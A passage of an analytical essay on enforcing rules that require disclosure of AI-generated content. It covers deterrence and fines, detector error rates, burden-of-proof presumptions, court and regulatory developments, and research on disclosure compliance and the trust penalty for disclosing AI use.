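In the break-even formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the detection rate. Studies of real offenders mostly find otherwise. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, which builds on a widely cited 2013 review, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One study of longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, found no apparent effect, and two studies found no convincing fall in offending when young people became old enough to be tried as adults. But California's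 "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can mean 25 years or more in prison, cut arrest rates by about 20% among people with two strikes.

Nagin accepts that more severe punishment can deter. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. But he sees diminishing returns, in which the first increase in punishment deters and later ones add little. The US National Institute of Justice, summarising the 2013 review, says that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

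Most of this evidence concerns prison and policing, and an advertising agency may weigh penalties more carefully than a car thief does. Research on fines is more relevant. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler) uses speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After a driver received a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending fell by 70%, while a higher fine had a limited additional effect.

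The evidence on companies is less clear. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) examined wastewater from American chemical plants and describes earlier findings as mixed. Where enforcement was already likely and penalties were high, raising either reduced pollution, and raising the likelihood of enforcement reduced it more. Where both were low, raising either was counterproductive. A new AI labelling rule with few audits and small fines would start from low levels of both, so a modest increase in fines might not produce even the small benefit that the formula predicts, although a study of one industry is weak evidence for this.

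Becker knew of the claim that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. He inferred that offenders must enjoy risk, because otherwise a rare heavy fine would deter them at least as well. Nagin's explanation is that being caught brings disgrace and lost work even when the formal penalty is light. An illustrator whose clients pay for human work might lose more from exposure than from a fine. If *r* is that loss, hiding pays when *b* > *at*(*f* + *r*), and publishing confirmed violations can replace part of the fine. A false accusation would inflict the same loss on an innocent illustrator, so an authority would have to confirm a violation before naming anyone.

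People also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. According to *How to Punish a Corporation*, corporate offenders often do not know how likely or how severe punishment is. A €400,000 fine imposed for one in 400 hidden AI texts may have no effect on someone who has never heard of anyone being fined.

### Getting by with smaller fines

Defenders of penalties can reply that a regulator can use evidence besides a detector's results to choose groups to audit at a rate above 5%, such as sellers with thousands of similar reviews or accounts that suddenly publish ten times as much. If it audits half of the items in such a group and detects 60% of the AI use, a fine of about €3,300 is enough. A larger share of the flags will also be correct, because a larger share of the items are AI-made. Polinsky and Shavell cite work showing that concentrating audits on a subset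 can be worthwhile even when the subset is arbitrary, such as taxpayers whose names begin with certain letters.

Targeting makes ruinous fines unnecessary, but it does not improve the detector. If everyone in the group uses a rewriting tool that cuts detection to 5%, the fine must be €40,000, and each innocent member again faces an expected fine of €200. Auditors can reduce that burden by examining drafts and other records after a text is flagged. AI users will also try to avoid looking like the group that gets audited.

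Colleagues and former employees are harder to fool with a paraphrasing tool, because they may have watched the work being done. Suppose the detection rate is 5% and there is a 2% chance that an insider will come forward with proof. The total chance of a fine rises from 0.25% to about 2.2%, and the fine needed drops from €400,000 to about €45,000. A reward might encourage such reports. Polinsky and Shavell warn that rewards open to everyone can lead to wasteful searching for violators, which here could mean strangers running detectors over other people's work. An authority could avoid this by paying only for direct evidence. Insider reports would not help with freelancers who work alone, because they have no colleagues to report them.

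Heavier penalties for repeat offenders can limit wrongful fines, because false flags seldom hit the same person twice if errors are independent. Suppose an authority warns authors after the first flag and fines them after the second, and each author publishes 200 items. At the audit and error rates in the example, about 98% of authors who always hide AI use would receive at least two flags, compared with 0.5% of human authors. The figure is 9% for violators who use a rewriting tool, so the policy works much better against careless violators than careful ones. It also lets anyone who breaks the rule only once avoid a fine.

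Shimshack and Ward (2018) give a reason to worry about such leniency. In their study of the US Clean Water Act, an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators. This was because regulators could maintain the threat while seldom carrying it out, not because infrequent violators were more responsive to it. With an unreliable AI test, though, the authority would regularly punish people who had done nothing wrong, and much of this advantage would disappear.

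Lower fines for people who report themselves can save the cost of investigation and spare offenders the risk of a large penalty. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender with a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine expects to pay $100, and so will confess if the fine for confessing is $99. Deterrence hardly changes. An agency that discovers an unlabelled AI image in an old campaign could report it and add the label while people are still looking at the image. But the discount has to match the chance of detection. With a fine of €33,333 and a detection rate of 5%, nobody motivated by money would confess unless the reduced fine were below €83, and a fine that small would not have discouraged hiding.

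### A platform that chooses its own penalty

These calculations treat the gain from hiding AI use as fixed. On a video platform, that gain depends on how good AI content is, how much it saves creators and how viewers react to a label. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that takes a share *r* of the revenue from each item. The platform can either require creators to disclose AI use and set a penalty *p* for concealing it, or require nothing and label whatever its detector flags.

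Human content costs *c* to make and has a quality of 1. AI content costs a fraction *δ* of that and has quality *v*, which may be above or below 1. The detector is right with probability *β*. Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction *h* of its quality, and *h* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, so some audiences hardly mind AI and others reject it. If the detector exposes concealed AI use, lost trust cuts the value further, by a factor *k*. Under a disclosure duty, each creator has three options.

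| Choice | Creator's expected profit |
|---|---|
| Work without AI | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − *r*)*hv* − *δc* |
| Use AI and conceal it | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*hkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |

Production costs are the same in the last two rows, so the choice between disclosing and concealing depends only on revenue. A creator conceals when *β*(*hkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* > *hv*, which happens when *h* is low. Creators with the most hostile audiences may avoid AI, since they would lose nearly all their revenue if detected. Concealment therefore attracts mainly creators whose audiences are moderately hostile.

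Wu and colleagues use *β* = 0.6, *k* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5 for their charts. With these values, if AI halves the cost of production and AI content is 1.5 times as good as human content, the platform's best penalty is about 0.31 times the revenue of a human-made item. About 32% of creators then work without AI, 21% use it and conceal it, and 47% use it and disclose it.

The platform's policy passes through three stages as AI improves. Until AI content is 1.3 times as good as human content, the platform keeps the penalty high enough that nobody conceals AI use. After that, deterring all concealment would require ever larger penalties and drive away content that viewers like, so the platform holds the penalty at 0.31 and tolerates some concealment. In this screening stage, the penalty discourages the creators whose audiences dislike AI most. Once AI content is about 1.9 times as good,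 the platform drops the penalty to zero and all creators use AI.

A platform that is free to choose would often drop the disclosure duty before completing this sequence. The duty helps the platform when creators adopt AI mainly to save money, because they keep the savings while the platform loses revenue if viewers discount the result. Requiring disclosure pushes some of these creators back to human work. If AI content is much worse than human content, few creators want to use it, so the duty changes little. If it is much better, the platform prefers that viewers watch it unlabeled. Very large cost savings can also make the duty counterproductive, because creators keep using AI and the label only lowers the value of their work. In the example with halved costs, the duty stops being profitable for the platform when AI content is about 1.36 times as good as human content, soon after screening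 begins.

"Optimal" here means best for the platform's revenue. The model leaves out harm to deceived viewers, so its final stage gives a public regulator no reason to deregulate. It does give regulators some reason to be careful about leaving enforcement to platforms. Once AI content is valuable enough, better detection lowers the platform's profit under a disclosure duty, so the platform has a reason to keep its detector mediocre. Disclosure always reduces creators' total profit in the model, so they have a reason to lobby against it.

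Wu and colleagues also assume that the detector is equally accurate on AI and human content. A detector with 60% accuracy would then wrongly flag 40% of human work, far more than the leading text detectors do. This doesn't affect their results, because they also assume that a free appeal clears every human creator. That second assumption removes the central difficulty of enforcement, because the platform could send every item through the appeal and so have a free and perfect detector.

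Suppose instead that one appeal in five fails and a wrongly flagged creator suffers the same penalty and loss of trust as a real offender. In the earlier example, with the penalty unchanged, the share of creators who work without AI falls from 32% to 19%, and the share who conceal their AI use rises from 21% to 34%. This is Png's effect, in which punishing innocent people makes innocence less attractive. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human work, the share working without AI would fall only to 30%, even with no appeals. Separate error rates therefore matter a lot for a platform that checks images and much less for one that checks unedited prose.

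The model also assumes the detector's accuracy is fixed, so creators cannot do anything to evade it. Suppose AI content is as good as human content and costs half as much to make. With a detection rate of 60%, a penalty of 0.11 times the revenue from a human-made item is enough to stop all concealment. At 5%, the penalty must be nearly seven times that revenue. A platform can impose a loss of that size on an established creator by closing the account, but someone who opened an account last week to post AI videos can open another.

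## Presumptions that shift the burden of proof

An authority cannot impose a fine, however large, until it can prove that someone broke the rule. Lawmakers could make violations easier to prove by shifting some of the burden of proof to the accused. A university, for example, could treat an essay as AI-written once a detector flags it, unless the student shows otherwise. The main argument for this approach is that the student knows how the essay was written and the university does not. But a student who wrote every word may have no way to prove it, which is the main danger.

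### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" covers two burdens. The burden of production requires one side to produce evidence on a disputed fact or lose the point by default. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the decision-maker is still unconvinced after hearing everything. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker has to be, although some works, including *Economics of Evidence and Proof*, also call this the "burden of persuasion". American civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

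If a university has the burdens of both production and persuasion and offers only a hunch, it loses even if the student presents no evidence. A rebuttable presumption based on a detector's flag would change this. In a mild version, only the burden of production shifts to the student, and if the student shows plausible drafts, the university must then prove its case. In a strong version, the burden of persuasion shifts as well, so the student loses if the panel cannot decide.

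### The argument from cheaper evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, set out an economic case for giving the burden to whoever can meet it more cheaply. Their model has a plaintiff, a defendant and a disputed fact X, such as the defendant's negligence. It relies on four premises:

1. One body of evidence settles whether X happened, and both sides have access to it and know what it contains.
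2. The court sees all of this evidence or none of it.
3. Presenting it is cheap enough that either side would do so if that were necessary to win.
4. The court wants to keep the expected cost of presenting evidence as low as possible.

Under the first three premises, the side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other side stays silent. A plaintiff who has the burden presents proof of negligence when it exists, and otherwise gives up and loses. If the defendant has the burden, the same people win and lose. The court therefore gets the right answer either way, and only the cost differs. The plaintiff pays only when X happened, and the defendant pays only when it did not. The plaintiff should have the burden when

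P(X) × plaintiff's cost < P(not X) × defendant's cost,

where the probabilities reflect whatever the court already knows.

A detector's flag changes those probabilities. In the earlier example, an authority checked 10,000 items, 100 of them AI-made, and got 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. Before the test, the authority should keep the burden unless proving AI use would cost it more than 99 times what disproving it would cost an author. After a flag, that threshold falls to 1.1 times the author's cost (99/90). An investigator who has only the finished text would probably have to spend more than that, so a presumption is justified under the model. With the average image detector from the earlier comparison, the threshold falls only to about 41 (1,150/28).

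Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to explain presumptions that courts already apply. A surgeon who leaves an implement inside a patient may have to produce evidence that they took care, because careful surgeons almost never do this. In the US Tax Court, taxpayers generally have the burden of proof because they have better access to evidence about their own finances. The plumber paid in cash has this advantage, and an author accused of using AI seems to have it too.

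In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) examines how strong the evidence should be before a court imposes liability. This is a different question from the one in this argument, though the paper is sometimes cited alongside it. Weaker requirements deter more wrongdoing but also discourage more harmless activity, because people fear a mistaken penalty. Kaplow compares the choice to a doctor's decision about surgery, which depends on how much the operation would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one, not just on whether illness is more than 50% likely. By this reasoning, a regulator could demand less evidence before ordering a label on an advertisement than a university should demand before expelling a student.

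It may also be wrong to assign the burden of proof to the party that can produce evidence at lower cost. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence conduct and finds that incentives are strongest when the burden falls on the party whose conduct is *not* in question. In a dispute over hidden AI use, that party would be the authority. Hay and Spier conclude that the burden does not affect conduct if the legal standard is efficient and their other premises hold. Their conclusion answers Sanchirico only to the extent that those premises describe disputes about AI.

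### Proving that no AI was used

The reasons for shifting the burden of proof fit some disputes well. If a regulator suspects that a chatbot provider switched off its watermark for a month, the provider's logs and test results can largely settle the question. The provider already has these records and can produce them at little cost.

An author accused of using AI has to prove a negative. A provider's log can show that an account generated a passage, but an empty log does not show that the author had no other account and ran no AI model at home. No body of evidence settles the matter, so the first premise fails. The third also fails for an author who kept no drafts and so cannot produce them. In the model, a party that has the burden and stays silent must be in the wrong, but a real author may be silent because they wrote the essay in one sitting and have no drafts to show.

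The accused can still offer indirect evidence that they did the work, such as drafts. Sharing drafts takes almost no effort if the author kept them anyway, and it reveals little besides the work itself. But drafts are easy to fake, since someone with a finished AI essay can ask the model for an outline and two rougher versions.

A version history is the timestamped record that programs such as Google Docs keep as someone writes. It is harder to invent afterwards because another company holds it. In *Harris v. Adams*, a Massachusetts case about a high-school history project, the version history showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had needed seven to nine hours. In November 2024 a federal court refused to suspend the school's punishment. But a cheat who knows the school will check can retype the AI text by hand, or use software that types it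 at human speed with pauses and corrections. The full history also exposes deleted passages, working hours and other people's comments.

Oral questioning is the hardest of the three to fake. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Justice Peter Lauwers cites an MIT study in which people who started with AI often could not explain their answers minutes later. Lauwers has noticed the same in lawyers questioned in court. However, questioning tests whether people understand the work, and someone who studies an AI essay for an evening may understand it well. An honest author who is nervous, speaks a second language or wrote the piece a year ago may do badly. Questioning each of the 189 flagged authors for 20 minutes would also take two examiners a combined 126 hours.

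### What rebuttal does to the numbers

Suppose the authority presumes AI use whenever its detector flags an item, and penalises everyone who cannot rebut the presumption. If 70% of the innocent authors and 30% of the guilty ones can rebut it, the authority penalises 63 guilty authors and about 30 innocent ones. The table shows how these numbers change when people keep better records or fabricate them more easily.

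| | Innocent who can rebut | Guilty who can rebut | Guilty people penalised | Innocent people penalised | Share of penalties that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal allowed | 0% | 0% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Starting example | 70% | 30% | 63 | 30 | 68% |
| Cheap record-keeping | 95% | 30% | 63 | 5 | 93% |
| Easy fabrication | 70% | 70% | 27 | 30 | 48% |
| Cheap record-keeping and easy fabrication | 95% | 80% | 18 | 5 | 78% |
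| Poor records and easy fabrication | 40% | 70% | 27 | 59 | 31% |

If *n* is the share of innocent people who can rebut and *g* is the share of guilty people who can, the odds that a penalised person is guilty are

(90/99) × (1 − *g*)/(1 − *n*).

Failure to rebut is evidence of guilt only when *n* is larger than *g*. When the two are equal, the rebuttal stage clears some people at random. When *g* is larger, as in the last row, it mostly clears people who prepared a false record. For 95% of penalties to be correct when *g* is 30%, about 97% of innocent people would have to be able to clear themselves.

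Records that take little time to keep can be worth the effort, but everyone has to keep them. If each of the 9,900 human authors spent five minutes on record-keeping, they would spend 825 hours in total. Raising *n* from 70% to 95% would spare about 25 of them a wrongful penalty, which is 33 hours of record-keeping per author spared. Software that saves versions automatically would reduce this time.

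A presumption also has to do better than the alternative, in which the authority keeps the burden of proof and treats each flag as a reason to investigate. Suppose investigators find proof against 30 of the 90 guilty authors and wrongly convince a panel that one innocent author is guilty. The presumption in the starting example would penalise 33 more guilty authors than investigation would, but also 29 more innocent ones. Few institutions would accept that trade-off if the penalty were severe.

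The accuracy of the flags matters even more than the rebuttals. If AI had made 10% of the items, the same detector would produce 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. The same rebuttal rates would then leave 630 guilty and 27 innocent people penalised, so 96% of penalties would be correct. With the average image detector and a base rate of 1%, only about 5% of penalties would be correct.

The values of *n* and *g* also depend on what people expect. If a magazine announces that it will ask for version histories, honest writers will keep them, so a missing history becomes suspicious, whereas it means very little if the magazine asks without warning. Hay and Spier observe that burden rules can work this way, by selecting one of several self-consistent patterns of behaviour. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007), which models courts whose evidence is imperfect and open to distortion,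 also finds that assigning the burden can help people coordinate. But cheats also learn from the announcement what to fabricate, so a presumption improves accuracy most when the record is easy to keep and somebody other than the accused controls it.

### Student misconduct cases

Universities rarely adopt a formal presumption, and the bodies that supervise them may forbid one. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, tells universities that they must prove an allegation and that students should not have to disprove it. A panel can still create a presumption informally if it opens a case because of a detector score and then asks the student for drafts.

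Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them involving AI. The university asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, and it dismissed about a quarter of the referrals. In March 2025 it stopped using Turnitin's AI detector. One cannot tell from the dismissals how many of the remaining findings were correct. In the starting example, the authority would dismiss just over half of the cases (96 of 189), and almost a third of its penalties would still be wrong.

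Courts have reached different results, partly because the evidence differed. In November 2023 the Munich Administrative Court provisionally upheld a university's rejection of a master's applicant whose essay appeared to be AI-written. The university had used a detector, but its examiners had also compared the essay with other applicants' work and with the applicant's own essay from the year before. The court treated this as prima facie proof, which under German law stands unless the other side raises a serious alternative explanation. In early 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had disciplined after a Turnitin report, finding that the decision had no valid basis.

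The comparison with an earlier essay supports the Munich decision more strongly than the detector does. Several detectors may make the same mistake about an unusual writer, but a sudden change in one person's writing is a different kind of evidence. Such a change can still mislead, because people improve and an applicant who was rejected once has good reason to get help that the rules allow.

### Suspected deepfakes in American courts

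In federal courts, the usual dispute is whether a recording is genuine. Rule 901 currently requires the party offering the recording to present only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine, and testimony from someone familiar with it is usually enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications. A party who challenges an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

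At that second stage, testimony from someone familiar with the recording would usually not be enough, because a good fake may have fooled the witness too. The committee makes the challenger go first so that no one can force an opponent to spend money defending a genuine video just by calling it a deepfake.

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight facts that could support a challenge, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). They include missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who has held it. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The list mostly fits Hay and Spier's argument, since the party offering a recording is often best placed to produce the original. It fits less well when a witness received the video through a messaging app that removed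 the metadata. Capra's list also includes the party's known use of generative AI tools, which is weak evidence now that so many people use them.

A detector score might not be enough to start the process. The judge would ask whether a reasonable person could find fabrication more likely than not, and in the example with a 1% base rate, only 48% of flags are correct. A flag would easily meet that standard at a 10% base rate, but nobody knows the rate among disputed recordings. If a challenger wanted to show the jury the score, they might also need an expert witness, because the committee's draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require one to explain how an AI system reliably produced its output.

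Neither draft is close to taking effect. In May the committee decided against an amendment on deepfakes for now, because courts had seen few examples, but planned to keep a text ready. Brinsa reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The survey did not capture fakes that nobody questioned. One judge's response described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced it. Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved draft when the committee met in October, and in November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

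Some experts doubt that courts can manage without new rules. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question the assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones (paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI predicted at the October meeting that no scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. If they are right, the low bar in Rule 901 will let in more fakes. The owner of a genuine recording will also need records of where it came from, because an expert will not be able to prove it genuine by examining it.

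Wilbur reports that Ontario's draft civil rules would presume material inadmissible only after a court had found it to be undisclosed AI content. This discourages concealment, but it does not help the court decide whether AI was involved. Lauwers takes a different approach to evidence that a party admits is AI-generated. Judges would not have to order the party to reveal the prompts behind it, but could refuse to admit the evidence if the party did not reveal them. The committee expected revised text in November 2026.

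### Presumptions based on withheld evidence

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets a more formal consequence for withholding evidence. It covers harm from defective products, including software and AI systems. Suppose a house burns down and the owner blames an AI system that controlled the heating. Under Article 9, if the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

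The court knows what it ordered and whether the manufacturer complied, so it does not have to rely on a noisy test. An innocent manufacturer can avoid the presumption by handing over its logs, so a refusal is stronger evidence of guilt than a student's missing drafts are. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, which gives a company a reason to record less unless another law requires it to keep logs.

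Article 10 also requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. This shifts only part of the burden of proof, because the claimant still has to establish a likelihood. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so courts have yet to test these presumptions.

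A similar rule for AI content could require a professional publisher to hand over its production files when a regulator has specific grounds for suspicion. The regulator would presume AI use only if the publisher refused. The same order against a private individual would cover diaries and messages, and even an honest person might have nothing to disclose.

The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content affects who has to prove compliance, although Article 50 of the AI Act attaches no legal presumption to it. The European Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory can rely on the Code's measures and show that it has carried them out. A provider that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate.

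It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the provider here because it can produce the evidence more easily than the regulator can. The provider designed the marks, holds the test results and can run new tests. It does not have to prove a negative, and a regulator can check its claims by generating marked samples. The burden mainly disadvantages small providers with unusual methods, which may find it cheaper to adopt the Code's measures than to prove that their own are better.

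### The presumption of innocence

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence to anyone charged with a criminal offence. This can include someone facing a heavy punitive fine, even if national law calls the fine administrative. The guarantee allows some presumptions against the accused. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport, and customs law presumed that anyone who possessed smuggled goods was liable. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this presumption, but held that such presumptions must stay within reasonable limits, take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

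A presumption based on a detector would be harder to defend. Customs officers could see who had the trunk, and few people carry prohibited goods by accident. A flag that is wrong 99 times out of 189 is a much weaker basis, and an accused person cannot effectively challenge a commercial detector whose workings are secret. University discipline usually falls outside Article 6(2), but a student would face much the same unfairness.

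Kaplow gives defenders of presumptions a partial answer. High stakes make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions more harmful, so they do not by themselves justify a stricter standard. The standard should depend on the balance between the two errors. In the starting example, the authority penalises about two guilty people for every innocent one, so the penalties do more good than harm only if a wrongful penalty does less than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true of an order to add a label, but it is very unlikely to be true of expulsion. An institution could therefore use a failed rebuttal to justify a mild step, such as a supervised rewrite, and keep the full burden of proof for anything more severe.

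### Unequal access to records

Even a presumption that works well on average can be unfair to people who have poor records of their work. Suppose half of the 99 innocent authors use software that saves every version, and 95% of them can clear themselves. The other half write by hand, share a computer or work offline, and only 45% of them can. Overall, 70% can still clear themselves and the authority still penalises about 30 innocent people, but about 27 of those people come from the second group.

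Brinsa similarly argues that if courts stop trusting what a recording looks like, they will rely on the record of how it was created, which usually belongs to someone. A company with an archive and a paid verification service can prove that its video is genuine more easily than a tenant who filmed a landlord on an old phone.

Institutions can reduce the gap by accepting several kinds of rebuttal and helping people produce them. A university could give every student an editor that saves version histories, and offer an oral examination to anyone who did not use it. This would better protect students against false accusations, but it would also give the university a detailed record of how each student works. To avoid monitoring thousands of students because a detector flags a few, the university would need to either let students keep their own records or open the records only after an accusation.

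## Duties to disclose AI use

Authors who want to rebut an accusation of AI use have to prove a negative. A disclosure duty avoids this by requiring only people who used AI to say so. According to a well-known argument in economics, honest sellers would reveal the truth even without such a duty, and buyers would infer that sellers who stayed silent had something to hide.

### The unravelling argument

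Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their result holds if a seller can prove any true claim.

Suppose five illustrators each sell one picture. AI made none of the first picture, a quarter of the second, half of the third, three quarters of the fourth and all of the fifth. Buyers who knew this would pay €500, €400, €300, €200 and €100. Each illustrator knows how much of their picture AI made and can prove it for free.

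1. If nobody discloses anything, buyers pay the average value, €300, for every picture.
2. The illustrator who used no AI proves it and gets €500.
3. Buyers now know that AI made at least a quarter of every remaining picture, so they pay €250 for those. The second illustrator discloses and gets €400.
4. Silence is now worth €200, so the third illustrator discloses and gets €300. That lowers the value of silence to €150, and the fourth discloses and gets €200.
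5. Only the picture made entirely by AI is left, and buyers correctly value silence at €100.

Economists call this unravelling. With AI, it fails at the second step because the illustrator who used no AI can't prove it. The fifth illustrator can just as easily claim to have used none, so buyers ignore such claims and keep paying €300.

The other illustrators stay silent too. The second illustrator can show the prompts behind a quarter of the picture, but cannot show that there were no other prompts. If the illustrator disclosed them, buyers would learn only that AI made at least a quarter of the picture. Pictures that fit that description are worth €250 on average, which is less than the illustrator gets by staying silent. Compared with a market where buyers know how much AI was used, the illustrator who used no AI therefore loses €200, and the one who used only AI gains €200.

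Better records would restore some of the unravelling only if they were cheap. Suppose an illustrator can prove the true share by filming the whole job, at a cost of €120. The first two illustrators film their work and keep €380 and €280. The third would keep only €180 by filming, but gets €200 by saying nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states more generally that complete unravelling is possible only if nobody would do better by staying silent and being taken for the worst type.

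A legal duty to disclose AI use is meant to secure admissions that the market does not produce. But the more people comply, the more others gain by hiding their AI use. Suppose people made 50 of 100 pictures, worth €500 each, and AI made the other 50, worth €100 each. If nobody labels their pictures, an unlabelled one is worth €300 on average, and hiding AI use brings in €200 more than admitting it. If 40 of the 50 AI users label theirs, an unlabelled picture is worth about €433 on average, and hiding brings in about €333 more. The fine needed to deter hiding therefore rises as compliance improves.

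Unravelling can be incomplete even when proof is free. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player learned a secret number and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts, but many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. They improved only after repeated feedback on their guesses. People scrolling through pictures online seldom find out which unlabelled ones were made by AI, so they have little chance to learn.

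### What honesty costs

People who disclose using AI often lose trust as a result. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In each one, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed it, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the fall.

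Schilke and Reimann attribute the trust penalty for disclosing AI use to a loss of perceived legitimacy. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a mandate would not remove it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which gives people a reason to disclose it themselves, but only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, people still lose less trust on average by hiding their AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below one half.

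Later studies found evidence of the penalty in creative and personal writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI wrote it or helped write it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for messages that AI wrote and for those it only helped write. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, includes an experiment that replicated the pattern.

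Other results are null or point the other way:

- **Policy arguments.** Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label.
- **News.** Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, tested 40 readers. Trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed, and readers checked sources more often after seeing a disclosure. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, which draws on work with ten newsrooms, found effects in both directions.
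- **Research abstracts.** *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study in which readers speculated about who had written an abstract when it carried no statement. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust.
- **Social media.** *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Creators chose whether to label, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

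Some of these findings are compatible because they measure different things. A reader can accept an argument and still think less of the person who had AI write it. *LLM or Human* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants trusted the text as much as before but considered its author less qualified.

Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that humans had written and told them that AI had written some of them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A disclosure duty that half of AI users obey creates that mixture, and the users who disclose are trusted less as a result.

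### Declared and detected use in journals

Academic publishing offers the best evidence on compliance, because most journals require disclosure and researchers can read the papers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure. Its full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found 76 that disclosed AI writing help, or about 0.1%. The disclosure rate rose from about one paper in 10,000 at the start of 2023 to roughly one in 230 two years later.

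He and Bu estimated actual AI use by statistically comparing the vocabulary of a large group of papers with that of known human and AI writing. This method gives a proportion for the group and does not classify individual papers. In early 2025, the proportion was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies a proportion of roughly 17%. He and Bu describe the result as 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one with a disclosure.

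That ratio is only a rough guide to how many people break the rules. The method measures AI content, so many papers with a little AI text could produce the same proportion as a few with a lot. It cannot distinguish AI polishing from AI drafting, and it may misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI writing. He and Bu also counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, although some journals ask for a separate declaration before the references.

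Where journals ask for disclosure may greatly affect how often authors disclose. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched engineering articles, excluding their reference lists, and found disclosures in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. These were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Rates are much higher in computer science, where *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosures in 64% of papers at the conference ICLR and 40% at EMNLP. It also found the same statement in 95 submissions, so a high rate does not guarantee that readers learn much.

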